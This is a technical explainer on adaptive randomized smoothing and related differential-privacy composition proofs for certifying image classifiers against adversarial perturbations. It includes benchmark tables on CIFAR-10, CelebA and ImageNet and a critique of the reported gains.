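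A classifier's label can serve as such a test. Suppose the tester reports an attack whenever the label is not "dog", and f returns "dog" on 99% of the noisy copies of the clean image. The false alarm rate is then 1%, and the test detects at most a fraction Φ(μ − 2.33) of attacks. This fraction is below one half as long as μ is below 2.33, so "dog" remains the majority label under every perturbation shorter than 2.33σ, which is the radius given by Cohen and colleagues.

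### Why the first copy may influence the second

Suppose the tester sees both m₁ and m₂ and measures the evidence by the log-likelihood ratio between the two inputs. If the input is x + δ, the evidence from a Gaussian step with parameter μ is normally distributed with mean μ²/2 and variance μ².

Once the tester knows m₁, they also know the second step's mask and noise level, which are the same for x and x + δ. Whatever m₁ was, the second step gives no more evidence than a Gaussian step with parameter μ₂. The two steps together therefore give at most as much evidence as a single Gaussian step with μ² = μ₁² + μ₂². Dong and colleagues prove this for any number of steps, provided each step's limit holds for every possible earlier output.

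Substituting a/σ for μ gives the budget rule:

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

Lyu and colleagues prove that the standard radius formula holds with this total σ. If the total σ is 0.5, the budget is 1/σ² = 4. A first copy with σ₁ = 1.0 uses 1 and leaves 3 for the second copy, so σ₂ = 1/√3, or about 0.58. With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 1.16, the same as for ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.5.

The split itself loses no information, because without a mask, averaging the two copies with weights of ¼ and ¾ gives a single copy with noise of exactly 0.5. Any gain must come from using m₁ to raise p_A.

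The dimension limit on unequal noise does not apply either. For a given m₁, both inputs get the same noise level in the second step, so the tester cannot use the length of the noise vector to tell which input it was. This holds only if every choice depends on x only through the noisy copies. If the mask network also received the exact average brightness of x, for example, the proof would fail.

### What a mask gains against per-pixel attacks

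In the theorem, σ₂ measures the noise relative to how far a perturbation can move the image used in the second step. If a mask halves that movement, the step can add half as much noise while using the same amount of the budget.

Lyu and colleagues apply this to attackers who can change each pixel value by at most r. Such a perturbation has Euclidean length at most r√d, where d is the number of coordinates. After masking, its length is at most r‖w‖, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared mask values. The second step can therefore lower its noise level from σ₂ to σ₂‖w‖/√d, even in pixels the mask leaves untouched. The certified per-pixel radius is the Euclidean radius from the budget rule divided by √d.

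For example, suppose the input is a 32 × 32 picture somewhere on a 64 × 64 background. A perfect mask keeps a quarter of the pixels, so the second step needs only half the noise. The first step gets no such reduction, because it has to locate the picture before any mask exists.

The mask does not help against an attacker limited by Euclidean distance, because that attacker can put the whole perturbation into the unmasked pixels, where the mask does not reduce its size. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this.

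### Results on images with distracting backgrounds

For their main benchmark, Lyu and colleagues place CIFAR-10 pictures at random positions along the edges of larger background photographs. They compare ARS with constant noise, with a fixed mask learned from the training data, and with UniCR, which learns one noise distribution for all inputs. ARS divides its budget equally, so σ₁ = σ₂ = √2σ. The table gives standard accuracy in per cent for σ = 1.0, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the calculated noise that a perfect mask would leave in the picture after averaging m₁ and m₂.

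| Image width in pixels | Constant noise | Fixed mask | UniCR | ARS | Noise with a perfect mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (no background) | 48.0 | 47.3 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 1.00 |
| 48 | 42.5 | 45.1 | 44.3 | 47.6 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 41.3 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 50.4 | 0.63 |
| 96 | 33.8 | 36.9 | 41.3 | 56.3 | 0.45 |

At a width of 96, ARS leads the best alternative by 15 points. Without a background, constant noise of 0.5 gives 63.6%, so the learned masks seem to achieve much of what perfect masks could.

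The ARS column rises with image width because the guarantee weakens. With σ = 1.0 and p_A = 0.99, the per-pixel radius is about 11 brightness steps out of 255 at a width of 32, but fewer than 4 at a width of 96. Methods in the same row can be compared fairly because they all have the same σ and d.

These results come from only 200 test images, with a failure probability of 0.05 instead of the usual 0.001. For a width of 64 and σ = 0.5, the main text reports 69.9% for ARS, almost 7 points ahead of the best alternative, but the appendix reports 65.4% for the same setting, a lead of only 1.4 points. In the experiment without a background, which used all 10,000 test images, ARS beat well-tuned constant noise by 0.5 to 1.8 points.

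Lyu and colleagues also tested Súkeník and colleagues' slowly varying noise. Smoothing with it was less accurate than smoothing with constant noise at every width and noise level in the main comparison. At a width of 96, they could not train a classifier with this noise to do better than guessing for σ of 0.5 or more, so those results are weak evidence about the certificate.

### Results on faces and ImageNet

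The largest certified gains are on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, where the task is to decide whether the mouth is slightly open. Lyu and colleagues randomly crop the photographs to 160 × 160 pixels so that the mouth appears in different places. A fixed mask has to keep almost the whole image, but ARS can isolate the area around the mouth. Accuracies are in per cent.

| σ | Standard, constant noise | Standard, ARS | Per-pixel radius | Certified, constant noise | Certified, ARS |
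|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94.3 | 97.0 | 0.002 | 68.3 | 84.7 |
| 0.5 | 91.0 | 94.3 | 0.004 | 45.0 | 79.3 |
| 1.0 | 83.3 | 91.0 | 0.008 | 21.3 | 49.3 |

All these accuracies are multiples of a third of a per cent, which suggests three runs on 100 test images. The gains in certified accuracy are large enough to be convincing even with so few images, but the smaller gains in standard accuracy are less certain. The radii are small, since 0.004 is only one brightness step.

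ARS improved certified accuracy only slightly on ImageNet, where the object often fills much of the picture. Accuracy rose from 48.9% to 50.5% at σ = 0.5 and a per-pixel radius of 0.001, and from 21.7% to 23.1% at σ = 1.0 and a radius of 0.005. For images stored with 256 levels per colour, a radius of 0.001 is too small to matter because it is a quarter of one brightness step.

Accuracy rose more when Lyu and colleagues also counted correct answers that the certification procedure rejects because they lack a majority. At σ = 1.0, it rose from 47.9% to 53.8%. Estimating p_B separately might make it possible to certify some of these answers.

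ARS took about 26 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 12 for constant noise. It also uses an additional network for the mask, and the baselines have no comparable extra capacity, so part of the gain could come from the larger model. However, its lead grew as the backgrounds got wider, which fits the explanation that masking reduces the noise.

### Does ARS adapt the noise to each input?

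Sun and colleagues criticise ARS for splitting a fixed noise budget, for not adapting flexibly to each input and for failing to generalise to Euclidean perturbations.

The noise in the second step depends on the input because it is proportional to ‖w(m₁)‖. Lyu and colleagues say in their conference slides that ARS learns to adjust the scale of the noise to the test input. But the total σ is the same for every image, so ARS, unlike Sun and colleagues' own method, cannot certify one image with a total σ of 0.25 and another with 1.0.

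Better composition theorems relax this only partly. As *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) explains, ordinary composition lets earlier outputs determine which algorithm runs next, but not how much of the budget it uses. Smith and Thakurta (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proved that for Gaussian privacy each step's share of the budget may also depend on earlier outputs, as long as the shares never exceed a total fixed beforehand. A rule that enforces this limit is called a privacy filter.

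With the same budget of 4 and a first copy that uses 1, the system may choose σ₂ = 1.0 and leave 2 unused if m₁ suggests that the image tolerates heavy noise. The two copies together are then equivalent to one copy with σ = 0.71, but the certificate still uses σ = 0.5, because other noisy copies of the same image or its neighbours may use the whole budget. The extra noise therefore increases the certified radius only if it raises p_A. An image that needs a total noise of 0.25 would require a budget of 16, which the filter does not allow.

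Lyu and colleagues suggest using privacy odometers to vary the total budget, but leave this to future work. An odometer tracks the budget used so far without a limit set in advance.

### Euclidean perturbations

Lyu and colleagues state the ARS theorem for Euclidean distance, so the claim that ARS fails to generalise to Euclidean perturbations is wrong about the theorem. The benefit of masking does fail to generalise, however, for a reason that is not specific to masks.

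A program with a single noisy copy at σ = 0.5 can itself produce the two copies from the earlier example. It draws a random vector D with variance 4/3 in every coordinate, independently of the image. Adding ¾D to the copy gives a new copy with σ = 1.0, and subtracting ¼D from the original copy gives one with σ = 0.58. The two new copies have independent noise. The program can then compute a mask from the first, apply it to the second and add whatever noise is missing.

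Ordinary smoothing with a suitable base classifier could therefore reproduce the votes and radius of any Euclidean version of ARS whose steps reveal masked or rescaled copies of the image. In the Euclidean case, adaptation may make a good base classifier easier to build, but it provides no extra information about the image. It does provide extra information when defending against per-pixel attacks, because masking lets the second step show the remaining pixels with less noise than a single copy could.

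*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives a multi-step Euclidean version. The process starts from pure noise, and each denoising step shifts the diffusion model's current prediction towards the real input and then adds new noise. The model sets the noise level for each pixel based on the partly denoised image, and a privacy filter stops the shifting when a pixel's budget runs out. The certified radius is the standard one for the total σ.

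The printed algorithm starts each pixel with a budget of 1/σ, but the proof requires 1/σ². The two are equal at σ = 1.0, while at σ = 2.0 the printed budget is twice what the certificate allows. This is probably a misprint, since doubling the budget should have improved accuracy much more than the experiments show. Anyone who reuses the algorithm should still correct it.

On 250 ImageNet images, the share classified correctly without abstention was as follows, in per cent.

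| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| Many-step denoising, 5 votes | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |
| Adaptive, stopped when the budget runs out | 61.2 | 44.8 | 31.2 |
| Adaptive, 5 votes | 60.4 | 46.8 | 32.0 |

In the rows with five votes, the system finishes the denoising five times for each noisy run and uses the majority label. The adaptive method clearly beats one-step denoising at the two higher noise levels, but its lead over the non-adaptive many-step method is only 1.2 points (three images) and 0.8 points (two images). Without voting, a noisy run takes up to 20 passes through the diffusion model, compared with one for one-step denoising. Five votes take more passes because the system repeats the final part of the denoising for each vote.

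### Composition beyond a single prediction

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the same kind of proof to attacks on training data. It combines differentially private training with Gaussian noise on the test input. The resulting certificate covers an attacker who adds or removes a limited number of training examples and also perturbs the test input by a limited Euclidean distance.

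Lyu and colleagues also hoped that composition could certify defences that update the model while it is in use. *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) makes such updates differentially private, but it guarantees only privacy and measures robustness by experiment.
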